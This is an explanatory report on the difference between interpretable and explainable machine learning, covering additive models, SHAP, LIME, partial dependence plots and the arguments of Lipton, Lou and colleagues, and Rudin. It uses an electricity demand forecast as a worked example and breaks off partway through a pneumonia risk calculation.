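# Interpretable versus explainable machine learning: additive neural networks, full transparency and forecasting

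## What is the difference between an interpretable model and an explainable one?

In machine learning, a computer derives a predictive rule from data, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. This rule, called a model, takes in measurements and produces a prediction. Some models are simple enough for people to read directly. Others are so complicated that people have to apply a further method afterwards to learn why the model made a certain prediction. Researchers often call the first kind interpretable and the second kind explainable.

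The difference matters when someone has to answer for a prediction. An engineer who grounds an aircraft because a model forecasts engine failure will want to check how the model reached its forecast against what engineers know about engines, and a regulator may require it. Kraus and Feuerriegel (2019) studied this case in *Forecasting remaining useful life*. They argued that a neural network, normally the hardest kind of model to understand, can forecast engine life and still be interpretable, and they defined "interpretable" very strictly.

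### One forecast, made twice

Electricity demand is a good simple example because grid operators forecast it every day and its main causes are familiar. Suppose it is winter and an analyst in France wants to forecast tomorrow's demand in megawatts (MW) from two features, or model inputs: how cold it will be and whether it is a weekend.

RTE (2020), the operator of the French transmission grid, gives usable numbers for the winter of 2018–19. Demand stands at about 85,000 MW when temperatures are normal for the season, and each degree colder can add up to 2,400 MW, because France has so many electric heaters. Add a weekend reduction of 8,000 MW (an invented figure) and the analyst has a model:

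$$\text{forecast} = 85{,}000 + 2{,}400 \times (\text{degrees below normal}) - 8{,}000 \times (1 \text{ if weekend, otherwise } 0)$$

For a Saturday three degrees colder than normal, the formula gives 85,000 + 7,200 − 8,000 = 84,200 MW. Readers can check the model as well as the sum. For a working day 6.5 degrees below normal, the formula gives 100,600 MW, close to the 100,000 MW that RTE expects in a cold wave of that size, which comes once in ten years. Readers can also see where the formula must fail without running the model. It subtracts 2,400 MW for every degree above normal, in July as in January, but a course text from Mines Paris, a French engineering school, plots the daily peaks of 2012 and shows that they no longer depend on temperature above about 15 °C.

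In practice, a computer would choose the numbers in the formula, adjusting them until its outputs came as close as possible to the demand on past days. This is called training. Forecasters use longer versions of the same sum. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) describes one with a straight-line effect for recent demand, a separate value for each day of the week, and a curve for the effect of temperature in megawatts. Another, in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), splits a utility's day-ahead forecasts for a week in June into parts for temperature, recent demand and season. In the paper's chart, the temperature part shrinks from Saturday to Sunday as the weather cools, and the recent-demand part carries Friday's unexpectedly low demand into Saturday's forecast.

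A neural network can use the same two features. It passes its inputs through layers of small calculations with many adjustable numbers, often thousands or millions of them. Training works as before. Suppose the network forecasts 85,000 MW for the same cold Saturday (this and the other network figures below are invented). That may well be more accurate than 84,200. But no single number inside the network is "the effect of cold", and printing out all the numbers would not help a person understand the forecast. The network is a black box. A draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, distinguishes two senses of that term. A model can be a black box because outsiders can obtain only its outputs, as with a secret two-line formula, or because nobody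 can make sense of its structure even with full access, as with a published network with a million weights.

So the analyst runs a second program on the network, which produces a bar chart showing an average forecast of 83,000 MW, plus 7,500 for the cold and minus 5,500 for Saturday, for a total of 85,000. This post-hoc explanation looks misleadingly like the formula's own arithmetic. The formula contains the 2,400 it multiplies by, but the figure 7,500 appears nowhere in the network. The second program calculated it by querying the network repeatedly. If the forecast were for a Tuesday instead, a reader could redo the formula's sum in a few seconds but would have to run the program again to update the chart.

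### How the post-hoc methods work

The bar chart above is the kind that SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) produces. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players and applied it to features. The calculation begins with the average prediction, which is the best guess when no feature is known, and then reveals the features one at a time. Revealing the cold first lifts the expected forecast from 83,000 to 90,000 MW, and revealing Saturday then lowers it to 85,000. In the other order, Saturday lowers it to 77,000 and the cold lifts it to 85,000. The cold is therefore worth 7,000 MW in one order and 8,000 in the other, and SHAP reports the mean. For a set $F$ of $M$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

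$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this division meets three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes in a way that keeps or raises its contribution. In the short formula, with independent features, each share is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. If the average day is at its normal temperature, the cold gets 2,400 × 3 = 7,200 MW, which the formula already showed. The network contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the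 value of another. Here, cold raises demand by more on a Saturday than on an average day. A single bar of 7,500 MW combines the two effects and doesn't show that the effect of cold depends on the day. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so software usually approximates the sum, often by treating features as independent when they are not.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small, simple model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered versions of the case at hand, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and collect the black box's output for each. They weight every altered case by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ for a case at distance $D$, and fit a linear model that may use only a handful of features.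 Formally, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

in which $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the black box $f$ near the case $x$, with $\pi_x$ as the closeness weights, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For the demand network the altered cases would be days slightly warmer or colder than tomorrow, and the answer might be "about 2,700 MW per degree, on days like this one". Such answers can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed it relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" happened to occur in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The method has a limit that its inventors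 state themselves: where the black box curves sharply even close to the case, no linear model will match it, although the software can at least measure the mismatch and report it.

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature across its whole range. To draw one for the demand network, the analyst takes every day on record, overwrites its temperature with 0 °C, leaves the other feature alone, and averages the network's forecasts. The analyst repeats this at 1 °C, 2 °C and so on, and joins the points. In symbols, the height of the curve at temperature $t$ is

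$$\hat f(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(t, c^{(i)}\bigr)$$

with $c^{(i)}$ the other features of day $i$. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of a book on these methods, applies it to a model of daily bicycle hire: predicted rentals rise with temperature up to 20 °C, flatten, and drop slightly around 30 °C. The same chapter warns about features that move together. A plot of walking speed against height will average in people two metres tall who weigh less than 50 kg, and a demand model that also used the month would have to forecast for freezing days in July, on which it has never seen data. Averages can also cancel. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) gives an example in which the plot suggests that a feature has, on average, no meaningful association with the prediction, and cautions that the plots can mislead when interactions are present.

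### The distinction as Kraus and Feuerriegel put it

In their 2019 paper, Kraus and Feuerriegel describe explainability as an after-the-fact analysis that accounts for predictions only "in a local neighborhood". Interpretability is stronger and requires models to have "complete transparency of their decision logic", so people should be able to understand how a model's predictions work for all possible inputs. They argue that post-hoc explanations come without guarantees about the model's structure and are often unreliable or misleading. They cite Zachary Lipton, Yin Lou and colleagues, and Cynthia Rudin for the distinction.

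Post-hoc explanations need not be local. Kraus and Feuerriegel give partial dependence plots as an example of local linear approximation and cite a paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. But that paper introduces LIME, which is local, while a partial dependence plot averages over the entire dataset. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* classes it as a global method, and the ISO/IEC specification has a subsection on global post-hoc methods. A better basis for the distinction is that a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, so it may not match what the model computes. The inventors of the post-hoc methods largely agree with their critics on this point. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

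The other half, that an interpretable model must be completely transparent, still needs testing. The demand formula fits it easily because it has only two features and three numbers. A formula with a thousand features is a less clear case, even if every coefficient is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that any user could follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they could inspect each weight. Conversely, Kraus and Feuerriegel call their engine model interpretable although one of its three terms is a neural network that they say works as a black box.

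### Rival uses of the two words

Other authors use these terms differently. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), whom Kraus and Feuerriegel cite when defining interpretable models, use "interpretability" for both kinds in *Interpretable machine learning*. They call it model-based when it comes from restricting the form of the model and post hoc when it comes from analysing a trained one. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term instead.

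In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that interpretability comes first, and that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group, survey writers in particular, tends to treat the words as synonyms. Zhong adds a proposal that defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can make sense of something, and explainability as the capacity to construct an account of it and communicate that account to someone else. On this view, they are two different activities, and one system can involve both.

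Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define the terms differently for physicists in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its link to what scientists already know about the subject. Either can be built in or added post hoc. Reading the 2,400 in the demand formula as megawatts per degree would be interpretation in their sense, and tracing it to France's electric heaters would be explanation. They conclude that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because one has to identify a part of a model before connecting it to anything. Under the 2019 wording, any neural network with a SHAP chart attached is explainable but not interpretable, so such models are common.

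The sharpest conflict is with Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST that starts from experimental psychology. In the report, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation is what the output means to the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should visit a mechanic. Broniatowski therefore counts knowledge of the mechanism as explanation, whereas Kraus and Feuerriegel treat it as central to interpretability. An advantage of Broniatowski's usage is that the designer has to ask for whom a model is interpretable, and a grid engineer and a householder would give different answers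 about the demand formula. But it has no separate word for whether people can read a model's workings from the model itself, which is the property in dispute here.

This report therefore follows Kraus and Feuerriegel's usage, with two changes. An interpretable model is one whose structure shows people how it reaches its predictions. A post-hoc explanation is an account of one or all of a model's predictions that a separate method produces after training. A model that has only this kind of explanation is explainable. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. The definition of "interpretable" leaves out the word "complete" because including it would settle by definition the question that Kraus and Feuerriegel's claim raises.

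## What did Lipton, Lou et al. and Rudin say, and do they agree?

Kraus and Feuerriegel set out to build a model that "fulfills the definition of 'interpretability'", but the sources they cite for the distinction between interpretable and explainable machine learning do not share a single definition. Lipton wrote that interpretability had no agreed meaning, and Rudin wrote that no single meaning could suit every field. Lou and colleagues did define it, but their definition excludes an unrestricted neural network.

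### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016) opened *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* with a common claim of the time, that linear models are preferable to deep neural networks (networks with many layers) because people can interpret them. Many papers made such claims without defining interpretability, and Lipton concluded that the word covered several ideas. People ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy score leaves out something they care about, and they need different kinds of understanding. A company that automates hiring wants productive employees but also ethical and lawful decisions, and nobody knows how to write ethics into the error that a computer minimises. A doctor may want to see similar past cases.

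Lipton separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which is whatever else people can learn from a trained model. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The electricity formula, which has three numbers, passes easily. Decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, are harder to judge. A balanced tree with 1,023 questions uses only ten of them for any one prediction, so a person could follow each prediction without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a prediction. What counts as "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so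 limited that there isn't much room for disagreement. No type of model passes this test automatically. A linear model with very many features, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. A question in a medical decision tree might pick out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and the 2,400 in the electricity formula is in megawatts per degree. A model with anonymous features is therefore not decomposable. The engine data, for example, come without the sensors' names, so Kraus and Feuerriegel can report a coefficient of −33.169 for sensor 9 but not what sensor 9 measures.

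Lipton also warns that a weight can seem meaningful but mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, a model without age can associate vaccination with higher flu risk.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model with the usual squared error, the error plotted against the coefficients forms a bowl, so researchers can prove that training will reach the lowest possible error, even when the training data are new. The solution is unique as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. This is reassuring if a grid operator's software retrains the model unattended every night. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep learning, whose training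 methods worked well in practice for reasons that researchers did not understand.

Human beings have none of these forms of transparency. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but the process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced the diagnosis. People who call human decisions interpretable are therefore using the word in its post-hoc sense. Lipton's examples of post-hoc interpretation include explanations in words, visualisations, comparisons with similar cases ("this tumour looks like these others"), and local explanations such as LIME and saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that would most change the output if altered. Such methods let people learn something about an accurate black box without having to replace it. But a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy users may end up with explanations that are plausible but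 false. Lipton points to reports that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in university admissions often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks depends on which of these meanings is used. Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many features. They can also lose decomposability, because they often need heavily engineered features to match a network that works on nearly raw data. In the engine study, for example, the linear term of Kraus and Feuerriegel's most accurate structured-effect network takes in summaries of each sensor's history, including skewness and kurtosis. These summaries have exact formulas, but an engineer may struggle to say what slightly higher kurtosis means for an engine. Deep networks have a clear advantage for some post-hoc purposes,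 because people can visualise the networks' learned representations or use them to find similar cases.

Lipton concludes that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say which definition they are using. If the model is transparent in one of the three senses, its designers can show this directly. If they offer post-hoc interpretations, they should state the purpose and give evidence that the interpretations achieve it.

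### A definition from Lou and colleagues

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, had already named theirs. A model is interpretable, in their sense, if users can understand what each feature contributes to the prediction. They therefore chose models of the form

$$g(y) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where each $f_i$ is a shape function, a curve that shows what feature $x_i$ adds at each of its values. The link function $g$ only sets the scale on which the terms add up. When the model predicts a number, such as megawatts, $g$ usually changes nothing.

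The curves may have any shape. In a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, strength varies almost linearly with the amount of cement, but in a complicated way with water and age. A linear model would be simpler, but Lou and colleagues argue that its slopes would be misleading because the true effects are curved. Their definition excludes complex interactions. If the effect of water depended on the age of the concrete and on five other ingredients at once, no curve for water alone could show what water contributes.

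Lou et al. treat intelligibility as a matter of degree. A table in their paper rates the intelligibility of linear models at three plus signs, additive models at two and unrestricted models at one. A year later, *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* added terms for selected pairs of features. Lou, Caruana and colleagues still considered these models intelligible because people can read a two-feature term as a heat map, a grid coloured by the size of the effect. In practice, a term counts as intelligible if it can be plotted and users can read the plot.

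Lipton equates this property with decomposability, which seems right. The property is much weaker than simulatability because its definition doesn't limit the number of terms. One of the 2012 datasets has 90 features, and the 2013 method is meant for problems with up to thousands of features. A user could read any one of a thousand curves and still not understand the model as a whole.

### Rudin's definition

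Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote about high-stakes decisions, such as parole and medical treatment. Kraus and Feuerriegel cite her workshop paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018). A longer version, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), develops the same argument.

Rudin says interpretability depends on the domain, so it cannot have an all-purpose definition. Usually the designer restricts a model's form so that the model is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, the designer may require the model to be additive, to obey a physical law, or to raise its prediction whenever a certain feature rises.

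For tabular data with meaningful features, Rudin often recommends sparsity, which means using very few features or rules, because people can keep only about seven things in mind. One of Rudin's example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Anyone can apply these rules in seconds, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, although a computer found the rules by searching the data.

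Sparsity makes no sense for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing. For these, Rudin instead describes a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and the result is a weighted sum of these similarities. The comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added later. However, they take place in a special layer at the end of a deep network, and the earlier layers remain as hard to read as before. Rudin evidently accepts a model as interpretable even if some of it is opaque.

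This fits Rudin's view that models lie on a spectrum. It runs from fully transparent models, where people understand how all the features jointly relate to each other, to models with only light restrictions, such as a requirement that the prediction rise with one particular feature.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin criticises "explanations" in the narrow sense of separate models that are supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, so Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

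The 90% figure is hypothetical, and how much it should worry people depends on whether they can compare the two models. A loan applicant who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether it is among the 10% that are wrong. The bank can check by running both models on the same application and comparing their answers. But even if the answers match, the models may have reached them in different ways.

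Rudin regards this as the more important problem, and illustrates it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016. By Rudin's account, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the race term in a linear model can compensate for a nonlinear relationship that the model cannot fit.

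A small invented example shows how this happens. A black box gives a risk score of 10 to people aged 20 and a score of 4 to everyone aged 30 or over. It has no information about which group a person belongs to. In the available records, the members of group A are aged 20 or 40, and the members of group B are all 30. An analyst fits this linear model:

$$\text{score} = 7 - 0.3 \times (\text{age} - 30) - 3 \times (1 \text{ if in group B, otherwise } 0)$$

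The formula gives 10 and 4 for the members of group A and 4 for those of group B, so it reproduces every score in the records. But it wrongly suggests that belonging to group B lowers the score by three points. One more query would reveal the mistake, because for a 30-year-old in group A the formula gives 7 and the black box gives 4.

This objection is serious, because an explanation can agree perfectly with a model on the available data and still identify the wrong features. But COMPAS is a limited example to use against explaining neural networks, because it is a black box due to secrecy. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. Outsiders may also be unable to run queries on COMPAS, whereas the owner of a neural network can run as many as they like.

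Rudin says only that COMPAS possibly does not depend on race beyond these correlations. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the argument and goes a little further, claiming that machine learning gives no evidence for ProPublica's claim after accounting for the curve in age. Both accounts come from one side of the dispute, and they address only whether the score uses race, not whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

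Rudin also complains that many explanations contain too little information to be useful. A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a network's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) reproduces a more striking result from 2018. Researchers trained two networks on images of handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and one with random labels. The two networks gave similar saliency maps for similar images, although the one trained on random labels could not have learned to recognise digits.

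Pairing a black box with an explanation model also gives the people responsible for it two models to troubleshoot instead of one. When an explanation looks odd, they have to work out which model is wrong. Judges also have to combine a score with facts that it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see it if the model were transparent.

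Finally, COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. This favors models with fewer inputs, but not additive models in particular, since an additive model with 130 features would have the same problem.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin also claims more generally that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, and people could use it instead. So an explanation of a model that people still need cannot be completely faithful.

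This is correct, but an account can fall short of complete faithfulness either by saying something false or by saying something true and leaving the rest out. Suppose the analyst takes the neural network that forecast 85,000 MW for a cold Saturday, changes the day to Tuesday, runs it once more and gets 92,000 MW. The statement "On a Tuesday, the forecast would have been 7,000 MW higher" is then exactly true of the network, but nobody could use it as a replacement for the network.

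Rudin discusses such statements, which researchers call counterfactual explanations. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. Rudin objects that a better-paid job might also have been enough, that the bank doesn't know which change is easiest for the applicant, and that the answer may change while the applicant is working on it. These are good reasons to doubt that the explanation is sufficient, but they do not make it false.

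Another of Rudin's examples shows even more clearly that an explanation can be much shorter than a model without being wrong. A lender's model consists of hundreds of rules and rejects an application if any one of them applies. One rule covers people with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. For an applicant who fits that description, this rule fully explains the rejection, whether or not any others apply. The lender can read the rule directly from the model. With a neural network, someone would first have to prove that it rejects every applicant of this kind, which may be very hard.

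Mistakes arise when people take a short statement to cover more than it does. The SHAP bar of 7,500 MW for the cold Saturday is a correct average of two calculations, but a reader would be wrong to take it for the effect of cold on any day of the week. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. This tends to support the distinction between incomplete and false, because a summary can be accurate. The general argument therefore shows that explanations of black boxes are incomplete, but people have to test a particular explanation, as with groups A and B, to find out whether it is also false.

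An important part of the argument still holds. If a short explanation leaves something out, someone with an interpretable model can look it up in the model, while someone with a black box can only consult more explanations.

### The defence of post-hoc methods

Even critics of post-hoc explanations grant that they can reveal a model's faults. Rudin mentions a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's body. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* accepts that an explanation sometimes makes it obvious that a network was looking at the wrong part of a picture. LIME similarly showed that a text classifier was relying on the word "Posting". An incomplete explanation can justify rejecting a model, since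 one clear sign of a bad clue is enough, but it cannot certify that a model is sound, because the fault may lie in what the explanation leaves out.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to the claim that explanations must be wrong. Scientists do not normally demand strict fidelity to the truth, and they routinely use idealizations, which are deliberate distortions that make a theory or model easier to work with. Physicists, for example, treat gas molecules as points without volume and still predict pressure well. Comparing explanations to idealizations works best where people know what the distortion is and when it matters. Physicists know that the simple gas law fails at high pressure, but users of a saliency map usually don't know what it distorts or when that matters. This is why it is important to separate useful idealizations from deceptive explanations, as Sullivan's full title proposes.

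*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that local explanations can show details that a global account would miss, so the two may complement each other. Critics worry that people will read their own expectations into unreliable explanations. The paper answers that human experts also suffer from confirmation bias, and that science has developed ways to manage it without giving up expert judgement. It proposes limiting what explanations may claim and testing them. This seems reasonable, but the defence then depends on the tests.

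*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises the criticisms it sets out to answer. Some critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives doctors only an imitation of understanding. One study found that the explanations did not improve users' trust in black boxes, and others found biases in the explanations themselves, which could make it harder to notice bias in the model.

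Leblanc argues instead that people should use interpretability and post-hoc explanation together. Reading a model does not answer every question about it. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets that look very different when plotted but give almost the same regression line. Someone who sees only the line cannot tell which dataset it came from. A readable formula also doesn't directly show which past cases influenced it most, or the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Post-hoc methods can provide this information.

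An interpretable model also lets people check explanations of its predictions. For example, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models can assign a share of the prediction to a feature that has no influence on it. If the model is readable, a user can see that the feature has no influence. Leblanc also cites a study in which different methods of ranking features disagreed less when the model had fewer features.

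This is a sensible position, but it does not justify explaining black boxes. Leblanc accepts that explanations are "necessarily wrong" and argues only that they are less wrong when the model is simple. Rudin had already said in a footnote that summaries of interpretable models can be useful, with credit scoring as an example, so the two agree about interpretable models. Leblanc reports no experiments and ends by asking researchers to test whether the combination brings the promised benefits.

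Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable model describes the model rather than the world. Scientists can use it to form hypotheses about the world, but they need other evidence to confirm them.

The same caution applies to interpretable models. Rudin notes that a feature's importance in a purely predictive model does not show that the feature causes anything, and Lipton makes a similar point with the vaccination example. Kraus and Feuerriegel are less careful when they suggest that a high coefficient for a moisture sensor could encourage designers to improve a machine's seals. The coefficient would be a reason to investigate the seals, but the moisture might just as well be a symptom of another fault.

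### How the sources compare with the 2019 wording

None of the three sources defines interpretability as complete transparency. Lipton describes several kinds of transparency, and a model can have some without the others. Lou and colleagues require that users understand each feature's contribution, and they rank types of model by how interpretable they are. Rudin places full transparency at one end of a spectrum. Kraus and Feuerriegel themselves use milder wording in their introduction, where they require the decision logic of "the model itself" to be transparent but do not use the word "complete".

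The table applies each definition to three kinds of model to show why the differences matter. The verdicts follow from the definitions, but the authors did not assess these examples themselves.

| Model | Lipton | Lou and colleagues | Rudin | "Complete transparency" (Kraus and Feuerriegel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity formula with two features | Transparent in all three senses | Interpretable | At the fully transparent end | Passes |
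| Linear model with 1,000 meaningful features | Decomposable but not simulatable | Interpretable | Restricted in form but not sparse, so it depends on the use | Unclear: every number is visible, but nobody can take in the whole |
| Readable terms plus an unrestricted neural network | Only the readable terms are decomposable | Not interpretable, because the network allows complex interactions | Somewhere on the spectrum, depending on the use | Fails |

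The bottom row matters most here because Kraus and Feuerriegel's engine model has this form. The model does not meet their own strict wording or Lou and colleagues' definition. Rudin's view is the most favourable to it, since Rudin's bird classifier also combines readable steps with opaque ones.

Rudin's examples also confirm that post-hoc explanations need not be local. ProPublica's linear model, as Rudin describes it, was a single formula for all defendants, so it was a global explanation from outside COMPAS. The lender's rule, by contrast, explains only one rejection but comes directly from the model.

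The two cases differ in whether the account comes from the model itself. Leblanc defines a predictor as interpretable to the degree that a given person can understand its decision process by considering only the predictor. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Lipton observes that some post-hoc methods try to work out what a model's parameters do, which is also the aim of transparency.

### A test for inherent explainability

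Lipton asked people to state their definition of interpretability, but a regulator also needs a way to check whether a model meets it. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. They call a model "inherently explainable" if people can explain the whole of it through its own structure, which is close to "interpretable" as used here. An explanation must be accurate, understandable to its audience and fit for its purpose.

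The test begins with a diagram of the model's calculations. Its designers divide the diagram into parts and make a claim about what each part does, supported by evidence. Suppose one part computes

$$f(\text{age}) = \beta_1(\text{age} - 50)^2 + \beta_0$$

with $\beta_1$ greater than zero. The claim could be that this part's contribution to risk is lowest at age 50. The evidence is that the derivative, $2\beta_1(\text{age} - 50)$, equals zero at 50, and that the second derivative, $2\beta_1$, is positive. When a part is too complicated for algebra, the designers can experiment instead, for example by removing it and observing how the predictions change. Post-hoc methods can therefore still contribute evidence about a part of the model.

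Next, the designers have to explain how the parts combine. Someone who knows what a model does with age and blood pressure separately still does not know whether it adds or multiplies the two effects. A complete explanation covers every part and every combination of parts, up to the whole model.

A regression with five features passes easily. In a regression with 10,000 features, each coefficient is simple to explain, but knowing that all 10,000 contributions add up gives most people no useful understanding. If the features fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications, the designers may be able to explain each group and then how the groups combine. Otherwise, the explanation will probably fail. The table lists this case as doubtful because people can understand all of the pieces and still not understand the model.

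Merry and colleagues think that most ordinary neural networks will fail. Their example has four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output, with 336 connections. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the structure doesn't show where a meaningful part begins or ends. There are $2^{336}$ possible sets of connections, or about $1.4 \times 10^{101}$, which is too many to check one by one. The network may still have meaningful parts, though, and a cleverer method might find them. Networks with few connections have a better chance, because the missing connections suggest where to divide them.

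As a demonstration, Merry and colleagues explain PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 features and three interaction terms. They explain each feature, sort the features into four groups, such as demographics and biomarkers, and then explain how the groups combine. They say each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, but that figure cannot hold for every patient because PREDICT includes interactions of age with diabetes and with blood pressure. Explaining the parts separately is therefore not enough, since a reader has to combine the figure with the interaction terms.

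The test still relies on human judgement, because the intended audience decides whether an explanation is understandable and whether the evidence is good enough. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how much the test proves. In one definition, a model is inherently explainable if and only if a complete explanation exists. Elsewhere the authors say that passing is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails might still be explainable. The second reading is safer, particularly for neural networks, where failure may only mean that nobody has found the right parts yet.

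Even so, the test makes disagreements more precise. When a model adds readable terms to a neural network, the addition is easy to explain and the network is the unexplained part. Merry and colleagues consider reporting what proportion of a model its designers have explained, but they advise caution because it is hard to know in advance which part matters most.

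## How does a sum of separate parts make a model readable?

In an additive model, each feature contributes a number that depends on that feature alone, and the model adds the numbers up. A reader can therefore study one feature at a time without keeping the others in mind. In Lou and colleagues' notation, with a starting value $\beta_0$ added, the model is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

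where $E[y]$ is the average outcome that the model expects for a case with these features, and the $f_i$ are the shape functions. The electricity formula is a simple example, in which the shape function for temperature is a straight line.

The link function $g$ matters when the outcome is limited to certain values. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum could fall outside that range. Models of yes-or-no outcomes therefore add their parts on the log-odds scale, $g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. They then convert the total $s$ back into a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

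### Adding up one prediction

Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. About one patient in ten did, so the sum starts near −2.2, the log odds of 10%. The curve for age adds about 0.35 at 86 and subtracts 0.27 below 50. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds a full point or more, and a very low diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) can add as much as a point. Take an 86-year-old with both of these signs, count one point for each, and suppose that nothing else in the model contributes:

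$$-2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.15, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.15}} \approx 54\%$$

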